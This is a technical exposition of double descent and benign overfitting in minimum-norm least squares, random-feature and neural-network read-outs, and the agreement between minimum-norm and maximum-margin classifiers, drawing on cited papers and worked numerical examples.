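Infinitely many features aren't enough to make the harm from fitted noise vanish. Suppose the ith variance is 1/i². The variances after the first k add up to about 1/k, so rₖ is only about k. It doesn't reach bn until k is of order n, so the error from noise never vanishes. Bartlett and colleagues show that among fixed variances of the form 1/(iᵃ · lnᵝ(i + 1)), overfitting is benign only if a = 1 and β > 1, where the sum of the variances barely stays finite.

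Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain when the number of features, p, is finite but grows faster than n. Bartlett and colleagues take variances that fall exponentially across the p directions and add the same small amount to each, as a little independent measurement noise in every feature would. Overfitting is then benign if the added variance, summed over all directions, is small compared with n but not exponentially small. If the added variance is too small, too many directions have original variances larger than it and count as strong.

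### Polynomials and waves

These theorems don't cover polynomials of a single input. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, sampled tanh(10x) without noise at 51 evenly spaced points from −1 to 1 and fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 100. As the degree rises, the largest error on the interval first falls, then climbs to more than 10⁷ at degree 50, where the polynomial has as many coefficients as there are points. This is the Runge phenomenon, known since 1901, in which a polynomial through evenly spaced points swings wildly near the ends of the interval. The error falls again from degree 50 to 58, but it doesn't approach zero, and the fit is not very close even at much higher degrees.

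Trefethen computed the fits with MATLAB's backslash, which he describes as approximating the pseudo-inverse. But backslash generally returns a different exact fit from the minimum-norm one. At degree 100, its fit has at most 51 non-zero coefficients out of 101. His curve is therefore evidence of a second descent for backslash's fit, not the minimum-norm fit.

Wein and Wojtowytsch used a minimum-norm solver, NumPy's `lstsq`. They proved that when the features are Chebyshev polynomials, which Trefethen also used, the fit to a fixed set of data points tends to the zero function in mean square as the degree grows. Chebyshev polynomials are orthogonal under a suitable weighting of the interval, and their size changes little as the degree rises, so a short coefficient vector gives a small function. A polynomial of high enough degree can stay near zero almost everywhere and reach the data points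 through narrow spikes. The error falls after the threshold, but only to the error of predicting zero, which is usually worse than that of predicting the average target.

Scaling fixes this for polynomials as it does for waves. Wein and Wojtowytsch divide the Chebyshev polynomial of degree j by √(j²ˢ + 1), where s is a positive number, so that high-degree terms need larger coefficients and add more to the norm. The minimum-norm fit to 1/(36x² + 1) then shows double descent. Trefethen likewise reports that his fit improves when he penalises high degrees with a factor such as 1/(1 + j).

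Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, study waves without any such preference. They choose p of D waves and n of D sample points at random, with signal strength 1 spread evenly over all D waves and noise variance σ² on the same scale. For large D, their formula for the excess error past the threshold is

1 − 2n/D + (1 + σ²) · (n/D)(1 − n/D) / (p/D − n/D).

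The test error is infinite at p = n and falls as p increases to D, where it equals 1 − (1 − σ²)n/D. Comparing this with the formula for p < n shows that using all D waves is best when σ² is below 1, and using no features is best when σ² is above 1. Even without noise, the error for p > n never falls below 1 − n/D.

### Sparse targets and other norms

Scaling requires the modeller to know roughly where the signal is. If only a few true weights are non-zero but nobody knows which, a natural alternative is the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute weights. This fit tends to keep the signal in the few features that carry it instead of spreading it over all of them. In simulations by Muthukumar and colleagues with 5,000 samples and 500 relevant features, it predicted much better than the ordinary minimum-norm fit.

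The minimum-ℓ1 fit handles noise badly for the same reason. It uses at most n features, so it concentrates the noise in n weights instead of spreading it over all p. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that its error from noise is at least a constant times σ²/ln(p/n). Raising p/n from 100 to 10,000 only halves this lower bound, but it reduces the lower bound for exact fits in general by a factor of about 100.

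They therefore propose a hybrid. A sparse method such as the lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm without fitting the targets exactly, first gives weights ŵ. The minimum-norm fit to the remaining errors then completes the exact fit:

w = ŵ + X⁺(y − Xŵ).

Gradient descent started from ŵ would reach the same weights. For Gaussian features of equal variance and s non-zero true weights, this hybrid has an error of order σ²(s·ln(p/s)/n + n/p) when it uses the best sparse methods, and no exact fit can do better by more than a constant factor. The first term is the error of the sparse method alone. The second step adds the n/p term and improves only the training error, so it makes sense only when an exact fit is needed.

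The ℓ1 norm also suits some targets that aren't sparse. Wein and Wojtowytsch fit powers of x to functions such as eˣ, whose power series has no negative coefficients. If x = 1 is among the data points and the degree is high enough, every minimum-ℓ1 fit also has no negative coefficients. Such a polynomial and all its derivatives never decrease for positive x, which limits how much the fit can oscillate between the points. For eˣ and 11 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, their bound keeps the error at high degree below 10⁻⁹. For sin(3x)/(3x), whose coefficients alternate in sign, the fits oscillate strongly at the ends of the interval.

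Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, give conditions for other norms. The ℓq norm is the q-th root of the sum of |wⱼ|^q, which becomes the largest absolute weight as q goes to infinity. Let q′ satisfy 1/q + 1/q′ = 1. Suppose that there are k strong features, which carry all the signal, and m weak features of variance τ. All features are independent and have light tails. For q above 1, the harm vanishes if k is much smaller than n and, ignoring logarithms,

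τ · m^(2/q′) · k^max(2/q − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ m^min(2/q′, 1).

The left-hand inequality ensures that fitting the signal with weak features would require too large a norm for them to draw it away from the strong ones, and the right-hand one ensures that there are enough weak features to dilute the noise. The worked example above satisfies both for the Euclidean norm, where they become 10 ≪ 100 ≪ 10,000. For q = 1.5, they become 1 ≪ 100 ≪ 464, so the right-hand inequality holds by a smaller margin. For the largest-weight norm, the left-hand side is 100,000 and the condition fails, because 10,000 equally small weights have the same norm as one of them. The weak variance would have to be far below 10⁻⁶ to satisfy the left-hand inequality. A scaling that suits gradient descent may therefore be wrong for an optimiser that favours a small maximum weight, as sign descent does with a single sample.

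The ℓ1 norm is the exception because its behavior depends on more than the variances. With suitable Gaussian features, its error from noise falls as σ²/log(p/n). Barzilai and Shamir replace the Gaussian values with random signs, ±1 for one strong feature and a smaller ±τ^½ for the rest. They prove that, for a suitable noise distribution, the excess error is at least σ²·ln(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. When there are enough features for every pattern of signs to occur, the smallest ℓ1 norm that fits the leftover errors is proportional to the largest of them. Minimizing the norm therefore sets the strong feature's weight to reduce the largest error instead of the typical one, and a single extreme noise value can change that weight a lot.

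The harm here explodes, but only at sizes that no one will reach. The proof needs p > 2n · 2ⁿ, which is 42 million features for 20 samples, and the bound doesn't exceed σ² until n is above 8,000. The same paper has a small experiment that is more relevant in practice, in which Barzilai and Shamir fitted 75 noisy samples of cos(3z) with 2,000 features of the form cos(jz)/j. Only one true weight is non-zero, which should favour the ℓ1 norm, yet the ℓ1 fit was clearly worse than the fits that minimised the Euclidean norm or the largest weight. So when the data are noisy, a sparse target is not enough reason to choose the minimum-ℓ1 exact fit.

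### Zeros in the feature matrix can add peaks

Scaling a feature to zero for some samples but not others can change the number of peaks in the test error. Suppose two clinics record different tests, so that 30 patients have non-zero values only in one half of the p features and the other 70 only in the other half. The least-squares problem then splits into two, each with p/2 features. Their thresholds lie at p/2 = 30 and p/2 = 70, so the test error peaks at p = 60 and p = 140. At p = n = 100, where a single peak would normally be, the average error from noise is only about 2.3σ² if the features are Gaussian and new patients come from the two clinics in the same proportions.

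Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, give a general rule for Gaussian data. They build a network that links each sample to the directions along which it has any variance. The ways of pairing samples with directions in this network determine where test error peaks. If the samples share the same set of perpendicular directions and each sample has some variance in every one, only the usual peak at p = n remains, however much the variances differ.

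Data augmentation can inadvertently create such zeros. Huang and colleagues made five copies of each sample by shuffling features within blocks of two or three, and the test error then had extra peaks. Shuffling doesn't change a block's sum, so the differences between copies of a sample have zero variance in that direction. They also found two peaks after pooling real gene-expression data with synthetic samples from a generative model. Such samples can vary in fewer directions than real ones. Earlier work they cite shows that choosing the distribution of each added feature can produce any number of peaks at chosen positions.

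A sweep over p should therefore extend beyond the region around p = n if features are missing for whole groups of samples or the training set contains modified copies of samples. Plotting the smallest non-zero singular value of X alongside the test error shows whether a second peak has the usual cause, a singular value close to zero.

### Contaminated training data

Real data sets contain gross errors as well as ordinary noise. *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (Werner, 2026) simulates such errors with 50 training samples, 20 relevant features and up to thousands of irrelevant ones. Some runs added 100 to the targets of 10%, 25% or 50% of the training samples, and others added 100 to a tenth of the feature values in those samples. The test data stayed clean. With enough features, the minimum-norm fit generalised very well and did better than several methods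 designed to resist outliers.

This is partly because some of these methods stop offering protection past the threshold. The Huber loss, for example, limits the influence of large errors, but an exact fit has no errors, so it also minimises the Huber loss. Werner notes that the usual algorithm for such losses, which repeatedly refits with lower weights on samples with large errors, stays at an exact fit if it starts from one. He also tried methods that first identify a clean subset of the samples and then compute the minimum-norm fit on that subset.

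Adding features also dilutes the effect of corrupted targets, which the minimum-norm fit treats like any other noise. If the features are independent with variance 1, corruption with a total squared size of E adds E/(p − n − 1) to the excess error on average. With n = 50, five targets that are off by 100 give E = 50,000, which adds about 1,020 at p = 100 but only 17 at p = 3,000. Corrupted features do less damage at large p. Adding 100 to a tenth of a sample's values makes its feature vector roughly 30 times longer, so a very small multiple of it matches the target.

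The minimum-norm fit can do better than robust methods and still not be useful. In Werner's runs with independent features and Gaussian true weights, the signal strength averages 20, which is also the excess error of predicting zero. At p = 3,000 with 10% of targets corrupted, the formula gives the fit an excess error of about 37, nearly twice as much. The prospects are better in his other design, where all features share a common component. When the true weights are also all positive, that component carries about 83% of the signal and forms a strong direction that the fit can keep.

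## Testing the prediction on random-feature and neural-network read-outs

The error formulas for the minimum-norm fit assume independent features, often Gaussian ones. Units in a neural-network layer aren't independent, because they all compute functions of the same input. But if the layer keeps its random starting weights, the read-out is still a linear model, and p is the number of units. So we can vary p on real data and see whether the test error peaks at p = n and falls again.

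### How to run the test

The test uses fixed training and test sets and one random layer as wide as the largest model. For each width p, the modeller computes the outputs of the first p units, fits the read-out weights with X⁺y, and records the training error, test error, norm of the weights and smallest non-zero singular value of X. Repeating this with new random layers shows how much the results depend on the draw.

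Using the first p units of one layer, instead of a new layer at each width, guarantees that the smallest singular value falls up to p = n and rises afterwards. The widths should be closely spaced around n. Belkin and colleagues warn that the peak is narrow, so a coarse sweep can miss it and make error appear to fall steadily with size. Near the threshold, the median over draws is more reliable than the mean.

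The length of the weight vector is easier to compare across widths when multiplied by √p. If every feature has a similar size, doubling the number of features doubles the entries of K, and the weight vector's length shrinks by a factor of about √2 even when the fitted function stays the same.

The four curves together help locate faults. Past p = n, a flat test error suggests a solver such as R's `lm`, and a non-zero training error has the same causes as those listed earlier for a large residual. If the singular value has risen again and the weight norm is small but the test error is still high, the fit is probably missing some of the signal.

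### Random Fourier features on images, speech and text

Belkin and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test. Each feature is a wave exp(i v·x), where x is the input and v is a random frequency vector with independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation 1/s. The bandwidth s sets how far apart two inputs must be before their features differ much. They drew n = 10,000 training samples from each of five public data sets.

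| Data set | Content | Inputs | Classes | Bandwidth s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 784 | 10 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs, in grey | 1,024 | 10 | 5 |
| SVHN | house numbers, in grey | 1,024 | 10 | 5 |
| TIMIT | speech | 440 | 48 | 16 |
| 20-Newsgroups | text | 100 | 20 | 0.1 |

The read-out has one output per class, with target 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

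On all five data sets the peak was at p = 10,000. On MNIST, the read-out at the peak could not classify new digits. The norm of the weights was largest there and fell steadily as p grew, and the accuracy rose above its best value on the classical side. Curth and colleagues repeated the MNIST run and plotted the error on an axis from 0.1 to about 2,000. The error is summed over ten outputs, so a model that always predicts zero would have an error of 1.

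Belkin and colleagues report a single run per width because the results varied little between runs. They found similar curves on MNIST and SVHN with random ReLU features, which are max(v·x, 0) for a random direction v. For SVHN, they had to add a ridge penalty of 4 × 10⁻⁶ to keep the calculation stable near the threshold. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the length of the weight vector times √p falls from about 695 with 40 ReLU features to about 159 with 4,000. The fitted curve has sharp bends with 40 features and looks much smoother with 4,000.

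Researchers had used random Fourier features for a decade without reporting this pattern. The features were introduced as a substitute for kernel machines, described below, to reduce the computation required, and they do so only when p is far below n. Some analyses recommend a p proportional to √n · log n, which is about 900 for these experiments if the constant is 1, so anyone who followed that advice stayed well below the p at which test error peaks.

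### The limit of infinitely many features

As p grows, the fit approaches a fixed function that doesn't depend on the draw of the features. Entry (i, j) of K/p is an average over p random features, so it converges to an expected value k(xᵢ, xⱼ). For the Fourier features, this is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2s²)),

the Gaussian kernel. The limiting prediction for a new input x is the sum of aᵢk(x, xᵢ), where the n coefficients solve K∞a = y and K∞ holds the kernel values for all pairs of training samples. This is minimum-norm kernel interpolation. It costs one n × n linear system, and no feature needs computing at all.

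The squared weight length times p also has a limit, yᵀK∞⁻¹y. This is the squared norm of the fitted function in the kernel's function space, and for the Gaussian kernel a small norm means a smooth function. On average, the scaled squared length never increases as p grows past n. This is because K divided by the number of features, for p + 1 features, equals the average of the same matrix computed with each feature left out in turn, and the inverse of an average is never larger than the average of the inverses. In Belkin and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the kernel limit predicted better than every finite width they tried.

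The width p must be large compared with n before the inverse of K/p is close to its limit, even when the individual entries of K/p are accurate. With Fourier features and p = n = 10,000, each entry is typically within 0.01 of its limit, but the small errors in the hundred million entries can combine to leave the matrix close to singular.

A theorem in the same paper gives a reason to prefer a small norm. Suppose that the targets have no noise and come from a function h* in the kernel's function space, and that the inputs are spread uniformly over a d-dimensional cube. Then, with high probability, any exact fit h in that space differs from h* by less than

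A · exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) · (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖)

everywhere in the cube, for constants A and B. The minimum-norm fit is never longer than h*, so it has the smallest bound. But the bound says little about images. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, (n/log n)^(1/d) is 1.009 for 10,000 samples and 1.014 for a million, so a hundredfold increase in data barely changes the guarantee. The case for small norms on such data rests on the experiments.

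### How a random layer adds error of its own

Two random layers of the same width give different fits to the same data. For a given training set and a new input, the expected squared error over draws of the layer is

(squared error of the average prediction) + (variance of the prediction between draws).

Only the second term comes from the randomness of the features, and it disappears in the kernel limit. A modeller can estimate it by fitting several read-outs on independent layers and averaging their predictions. The average still fits every training target exactly. If the average has a much lower test error than a typical single read-out, the layer is too narrow.

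Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the full test-error curve for such a layer. The inputs and the random first-layer weights are both drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions. The number of samples n, the width p and the dimension d all go to infinity while p/d and n/d stay fixed. Because the width is separate from the input dimension, changing it doesn't change the task, unlike in the fully specified linear model.

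The error peaks at p = n even if the target is a noiseless linear function of the inputs, because each feature has a nonlinear part that the target lacks. When the input to a ReLU unit is a standard Gaussian number, a straight line accounts for 73% of the variance of its output, and the nonlinear part accounts for the remaining 27%. Since max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0) = u, pairs of opposite units could reproduce a linear function exactly, but a random layer has no such pairs. Mei and Montanari show that, in their limit, replacing the nonlinear parts with independent Gaussian noise leaves the test error unchanged. The nonlinear parts of a finite layer thus act as noise, which the exact fit magnifies at the threshold.

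They report that bias and variance both diverge there, whereas in ordinary linear regression only the variance does. This result depends partly on how they define bias, which is as the error that remains after averaging over the noise in the targets, with the data and the random layer held fixed. Error from an unlucky draw of the layer therefore counts as bias, but it would count as variance if they also averaged over draws.

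In the computed curves, the test error at any fixed ridge penalty was lowest for the widest networks. The best penalty depends on the noise. Above a critical signal-to-noise ratio, the best model is a very wide one with a penalty approaching zero. With independent features of equal variance, by contrast, some ridge penalty always helps.

Mei and Montanari prove their theorem for a positive penalty that stays fixed while the dimensions grow, and take the penalty to zero only afterwards. They conjecture that the minimum-norm fit has the same error but leave the proof to later work. Simulations with a penalty of 10⁻⁸, averaged over 20 draws, agree closely with the formula.

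### Random projections of a fixed data set

The weak-features calculation also kept the problem fixed as p grew, but it had no first descent in the example above. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections* (Bach, 2024) obtains both descents with linear features. Each sample has d original features, and the model is fit to only p random weighted sums of them. The variance of the original data may differ greatly between directions.

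Unequal variances make the first descent possible. The high-variance directions dominate every random sum, so if they carry much of the signal, a few sums capture a good part of it. In Bach's example, with n = 200 and d = 400, a predictor that always outputs zero has an excess error of 1. As the number of sums p grows, the error first falls, then spikes at p = 200 and falls again out to p = 800. The variance rises to infinity at p = n and then declines. The bias can fall and then rise before this threshold. It also diverges at p = n, because the part of the signal that the random sums don't capture acts as noise in the training targets.

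Once p is much larger than d, further projections add no information, and the fit approaches the minimum-norm fit on the original d features. Bach describes this end point by a single number κ, the solution of

μ₁/(μ₁ + κ) + μ₂/(μ₂ + κ) + … = n,

where the μᵢ are the variances along the d perpendicular directions of the data. On average, the fit keeps a fraction μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) of the signal in direction i, which matches the ridge fit to unlimited data that Dereziński and colleagues derived for their surrogate design. In the earlier example with ten strong directions among 10,000 weak ones, κ is 0.109 and the strong directions keep 90%, close to the 91% from the rougher calculation there. The number of random features determines how near the model is to this end point, while the spectrum of the data determines how good the end point is.

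### Read-outs from quantum circuits

A quantum extreme learning machine also trains only a linear read-out, but its features come from a physical system. A fixed quantum circuit encodes the input, and each feature is the average result of one kind of measurement on the circuit. Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design*, simulated such circuits on ordinary computers with n = 90 training samples and up to 276 features. In the synthetic tests, they averaged each point over 3,200 random choices of features and true weights, and they fitted every read-out with the pseudo-inverse.

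Meyer and colleagues also used three real data sets: California house prices, the progression of diabetes, and one-minute returns of Apple shares. For each data set they tried three circuits, which encode the input 1, 4 or 16 times, and averaged over 200 random subsets of features at each width. All nine curves have a pronounced peak around p = n. These runs are a better test of the peak's location than of the far end of the curve, because the widest model has only about three features per sample. Meyer and colleagues add that the error is not guaranteed to be lower after the peak than before it.

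Real quantum hardware can only estimate each feature by averaging a finite number of measurements, or "shots". In the synthetic tests, fewer shots lowered the peak and the error everywhere to the right of it. Each measurement gives +1 or −1, so averaging m shots leaves a variance of at most 1/m in each feature. Across p features, this noise adds at most p/m to each diagonal entry of K and much less to the off-diagonal entries, which resembles a ridge penalty. At p = 90, the addition is at most 0.9 with 100 shots and 0.009 with 10,000. Fewer shots help only while the fit needs the extra penalty, because they also add noise to the features of new inputs.

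One circuit, which Meyer and colleagues chose for its strongly correlated features, produced a second peak away from p = n. Estimating the features from 1,000 shots suppressed this peak but not the one at p = n. Their theory predicts that shot noise weakens the correlations, but it doesn't explain what causes the second peak.

### Reconstructing ocean temperatures from a few sensors

Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, studied a read-out with no neural network or random layer. They summarised 1,381 weekly maps of sea-surface temperature by the 100 spatial patterns, or modes, that account for most of the variation. To reconstruct a new map of 44,219 points from a few sensors, they estimated the strength of each mode with the pseudo-inverse. Each sensor supplies one equation and each mode is one feature, so p stays at 100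 while n varies. The curve therefore shows the effect of adding samples, not of widening the model.

The error spiked at n = 100, reaching about ten times the typical variation in the data with carefully placed sensors and more than a hundred times with random sensors. The smallest eigenvalue of K was about 10⁻⁷ for the carefully placed sensors and 10⁻¹⁰ for the random ones. Klishin and colleagues also tested all 16 combinations of two sensor layouts, noisy or exact readings, full maps or maps containing only the 100 modes, and the pseudo-inverse or a ridge-type estimate. No spike appeared with the ridge-type estimate, or when the readings were exact and the maps contained only the 100 modes.

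With random sensors, the error jumped at the 24th sensor, long before the threshold. That sensor was in a place where the 100 modes barely vary, so its reading was mostly noise. Comparing the eigenvalues of K with its diagonal entries distinguishes this fault from the usual one. A single bad sample has a short feature vector, which produces both a small diagonal entry and a small eigenvalue. If an eigenvalue is small but all the diagonal entries are large, the samples are nearly dependent. The same check works for any read-out with an unexpected peak at p > n.

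Klishin and colleagues predicted the whole error curve from the measured modes and sensor positions, without assuming random features. Their formula took 3 seconds, compared with about 50 minutes for direct averaging, and reproduced even the small jumps in the curve. They point out that simulation methods of this kind commonly use exactly as many sampling points as modes, which is the worst choice. In a model of a nonlinear wave equation with 0.1% measurement noise, this choice gave pseudo-inverse errors about a million times the scale of the data once there were more than four modes.

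### Whether p measures the same thing on both sides

Curth and colleagues accept these curves but argue that adding features has different effects below and above p = n. They split p into the number of dimensions that least squares fits, which stops growing at n, and the number of "excess" features.

They tested this by varying the two numbers separately on the MNIST data. They computed the principal components of the features, which are the directions of greatest variation in the training set, and fitted the read-out to a chosen number of them. Adding components while the number of excess features stayed fixed gave the classical U-shaped error curve, whereas adding excess features with the number of components fixed only lowered the error. They could move the peak away from p = n or remove it by switching from adding components to adding excess features at 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 components.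 Switching several times produced several peaks, some beyond n. A second descent can therefore occur in models that never fit their training data exactly.

They propose replacing p with an effective number of parameters. Any least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets, ŷ(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ, and the effective number is

n × the average of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)² over a chosen set of inputs.

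On the training inputs, the effective number of parameters equals p up to the interpolation threshold and n afterwards. On test inputs, it peaks at the threshold and then falls. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters on test inputs, the curve folded back on itself and the double descent disappeared.

The fold is less surprising once the measure is written in terms of noise. If the training targets have independent noise of variance σ², the variance of a prediction is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The effective number on test inputs is therefore the fitted noise multiplied by n/σ². For n = 100 independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the earlier formulas give these values:

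| p | Effective number on test inputs |
|---|---|
| 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 11 |

Plotting error against this number amounts to plotting error against one of its own components. The number is still useful because computing it requires test inputs but no test targets. In an experiment with boosted decision trees, Curth and colleagues found that it could help choose between models that all had zero training error.

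But the effective number doesn't determine the error. In the weak-features example with 40 samples, the models with 20 and 80 features have effective numbers of 42 and 41 but excess errors of 1.64 and 0.81. Curth and colleagues find the same on MNIST, where excess features reduce the effective number and also lower the error at a given number of components. The objection therefore holds against the claim that statistics needs a new law relating error to complexity. Even so, with the data and solver fixed, adding random features past n can produce a better model than any smaller one. With the pseudo-inverse and generic features, the switch between the two kinds of growth also happens automatically at p = n.

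### Networks that learn their features

When training changes all the layers, p is no longer the number of fixed features. Belkin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits and found the peak at about 40,000 total weights, which is the number of samples times the number of classes. A network with only about 50 hidden units has that many weights. If the first layer were frozen, the threshold would be at about 4,000 units.

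Belkin and colleagues also changed their training procedure at the threshold. Below it, each network started from the trained weights of the next smaller one, the step size decreased during training, and training stopped once the network classified every sample correctly. Above it, networks started from random weights and trained for 6,000 passes over the data at a constant step size. Part of the difference between the two sides could therefore come from the change in training. They repeated the MNIST experiment with random starting weights for every network and could still make out the double descent, though the results varied much more.

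The linear theory does apply to a fully trained network whose weights barely move. Near the starting weights θ₀, the output is approximately

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

which is linear in the weight changes θ − θ₀. The features are the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight, evaluated at the start. Gradient descent on this model finds the exact fit with the smallest weight change. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe this as the "lazy" regime, which very wide networks reach if their weights have a suitable scale. Training then behaves like regression with a fixed kernel. One way to check for it is to compute K from these derivatives before and after training. If K has changed substantially, the starting features don't describe the trained network.

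Outside this regime the network learns its features, and the minimum-norm results are only an analogy. The peak at 40,000 weights matches a count of equations and unknowns, but that count is the same whether or not the features change during training, so the match isn't evidence of lazy training. For networks that learn features, Huang and Deng review other theories that track how the whole population of units changes during training. Curth and colleagues left deep networks out of their analysis and suggest looking for a similar pair of hidden axes in them.

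A common intermediate case is a new read-out fitted to the frozen last layer of a trained network. This read-out is a linear model, so the results on the pseudo-inverse and its null space still hold. The error formulas, however, assume that the features are independent of the noise in y. If the layer was trained on the same samples and targets, its features depend on that noise, and the formulas can be badly wrong. If it was trained on other data, the assumption holds, and the modeller can vary p by taking random subsets of the layer's units.

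## Choosing between minimum-norm and maximum-margin classifiers

Most of the read-outs that researchers tested on real data were classifiers fitted by least squares, as if class labels were measurements. A classifier only needs the sign of its output to be right, so the maximum-margin classifier allows outputs of any size above a minimum on the correct side. In the cases that theorists have solved, this removes the peak at p = n. With enough features, the maximum-margin classifier and minimum-norm least squares have exactly the same weights.

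### Equal to 1, or at least 1

Give the two classes the labels 1 and −1, and predict the class of a new input x from the sign of wᵀx. The two rules are:

- **Minimum norm:** the shortest w with yᵢwᵀxᵢ = 1 for every sample i.
- **Maximum margin:** the shortest w with yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every sample i.

The first rule is the minimum-norm fit to the labels, because yᵢwᵀxᵢ = 1 is equivalent to wᵀxᵢ = yᵢ. The second is the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM). Sample i is |wᵀxᵢ|/‖w‖ from the boundary wᵀx = 0, so the nearest sample is 1/‖w‖ away and the shortest w gives the widest margin. The solution is a weighted sum of the samples on the margin, which are called support vectors.

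Suppose two samples, (1, 0) and (1.5, 1.32), both have label 1. The maximum-margin weights are (1, 0), which give outputs of 1 and 1.5. The minimum-norm fit has to bring the second output down to 1, because least squares penalizes an output that is too high even when the class is right. Its weights are therefore (1, −0.38). The second weight is negative even though the second feature is zero in the first sample and positive in the second, which has label 1.

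### Where gradient descent on the logistic loss ends up

Few people who train a classifier by gradient descent choose either rule explicitly. They usually minimise the logistic loss, the sum of log(1 + exp(−yᵢwᵀxᵢ)) over the samples. If the data are linearly separable, some w classifies every training sample correctly, and making that w longer lowers the loss. No finite w therefore minimises the loss, and the weights grow without limit during training.

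Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights still converges to the maximum-margin direction for any separable data set and any starting weights, provided the step size is small enough. For the logistic loss, the step size must be below 8/s₁², where s₁ is the largest singular value of X. After t steps, the weights are ŵ · log t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all data sets, where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution.

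Once the outputs are large, sample i enters the gradient with a weight of about exp(−yᵢwᵀxᵢ), so the samples with the smallest margins soon outweigh all others. The updates, and therefore the limiting direction, become positive combinations of these samples, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution. In the example, the first weight grows like log t, so the contribution of the second sample falls like 1/t^1.5. These contributions have a finite sum, so the second weight converges while the first keeps growing, and the direction tends to (1, 0).

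Zhao compares this with least squares. In both cases, gradient descent picks one of infinitely many rules with zero training error, but in classification only the direction of the weight vector converges. The null-space part of the starting weights stays fixed in both cases, but in classification it becomes negligible as the rest of the weight vector grows.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is extremely slow, with the angle shrinking like 1/log t. Halving the angle therefore requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. The training loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so a loss near zero is weak evidence that the direction has converged. Validation loss can even rise while the classifier improves, because longer weights increase the loss on each remaining mistake. Soudry and colleagues' result is a reason to monitor validation error as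 well as validation loss.

The loss and optimiser also matter. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the output, and showed that it fails for heavier tails. For the exponential loss, the paper also proved that raising the step size as the gradients vanish speeds up convergence to a rate of log(t)/√t. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to other directions. They also warn that including a column of ones in X can give a different boundary from the standard SVM, which leaves the intercept out of the length of w.

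### When the two rules give the same weights

If K = XXᵀ is invertible, the minimum-norm weights are w = Xᵀa, where a = K⁻¹y. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020) proved in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* that every sample is a support vector exactly when every product yᵢaᵢ is positive. In that case, the minimum-norm and maximum-margin classifiers are the same.

To see why, suppose all the products are positive and let w′ be any weights that satisfy the maximum-margin conditions. Since yᵢ² = 1,

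wᵀw′ = Σ aᵢxᵢᵀw′ = Σ (yᵢaᵢ)(yᵢxᵢᵀw′) ≥ Σ yᵢaᵢ = yᵀK⁻¹y = ‖w‖².

But wᵀw′ is at most ‖w‖ · ‖w′‖, so w′ is at least as long as w. The minimum-norm fit is therefore also the maximum-margin solution.

Now suppose that one product yᵢaᵢ is negative. Raise the required output of that sample from 1 to 1 + t and leave the others at 1. The squared length of the shortest fit changes by 2t · yᵢaᵢ + t²(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, which is negative for small t. The new weights still satisfy the maximum-margin conditions and are shorter, so the two rules differ. (If a product is exactly zero and none is negative, the rules agree but that sample contributes nothing.)

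In the example, both labels are 1, so the products are the entries of K⁻¹y, which are 1.43 and −0.29. The negative entry belongs to the sample whose output the minimum-norm fit had to lower. If the inner product of the two samples is 0.5 instead of 1.5, the entries are 0.93 and 0.13, and both rules give the same classifier.

Hsu and colleagues also give an equivalent condition that is easier to interpret. Let f₋ᵢ be the minimum-norm fit to all samples except i, and dᵢ the distance from xᵢ to the span of those other samples. Then

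yᵢaᵢ = (1 − yᵢf₋ᵢ(xᵢ))/dᵢ².

The minimum-norm and maximum-margin classifiers agree when fitting all the other samples never gives the left-out sample a correct output of 1 or more. The example fails this condition because fitting the first sample alone gives the second an output of 1.5. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) applies the same test to kernel methods, where K contains the kernel values.

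### How many features agreement takes

Suppose the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and the labels are independent of the features. When p is much larger than n, the output of f₋ᵢ on the omitted sample is Gaussian with variance close to n/p. The largest of n such outputs is about √(2 log n) · √(n/p), where log is the natural logarithm. This stays below 1 if p is greater than 2n · log n.

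In *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) proved that this is the exact threshold for such features when n is large. For other independent features with light tails, they proved that agreement is unlikely unless p is at least of order n · log n, which matches an upper bound by Hsu and colleagues. In simulations with six feature distributions, including some that the theory doesn't cover, the change appeared to occur at the same place. They conjecture that the ℓ1 versions of the two rules agree only at much larger p.

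With 1,000 samples and random labels, the data become separable near p = 500, because Cover's theorem puts the threshold at n/2. Least squares can fit the labels exactly once p reaches 1,000. The minimum-norm and maximum-margin classifiers usually coincide only above p ≈ 13,800.

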